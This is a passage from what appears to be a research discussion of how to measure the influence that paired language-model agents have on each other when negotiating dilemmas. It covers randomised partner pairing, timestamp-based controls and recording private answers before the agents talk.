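Most of the evidence here comes from the opening messages. They rule out a large positive effect without any assumption about how the models' choices are related. However, this conclusion requires assuming that an opening proposal is what the model would have decided alone, and a model that expects to bargain may open with a higher demand.

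If researchers randomly pair the need model with either the merit model or another partner, any systematic difference in its final answers must come from the partner. The comparison would not show whether the partner's proposals or its style made the difference, which is Manski's distinction between endogenous and contextual effects. Like the partner swaps described earlier, it would also miss the effects of anything both partners do alike.

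Exact timestamps can provide accidental controls. If a network fault delays the merit model's message until after the need model has answered, the log contains an answer the need model gave without seeing that message. Such answers are useful as controls only if faults are unrelated to the dilemmas. Complicated disputes, for example, may produce longer messages that fail to arrive more often.

Logs can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training, because they involve only finished models. Operators could make the other distinctions much easier to draw by having each agent record a private answer before it reads its partner's first message. They should keep that answer out of the conversation, because seeing its own earlier answer could make an agent less likely to yield to its partner, as happened with the smaller Qwen model in Ni and Zou's experiment.
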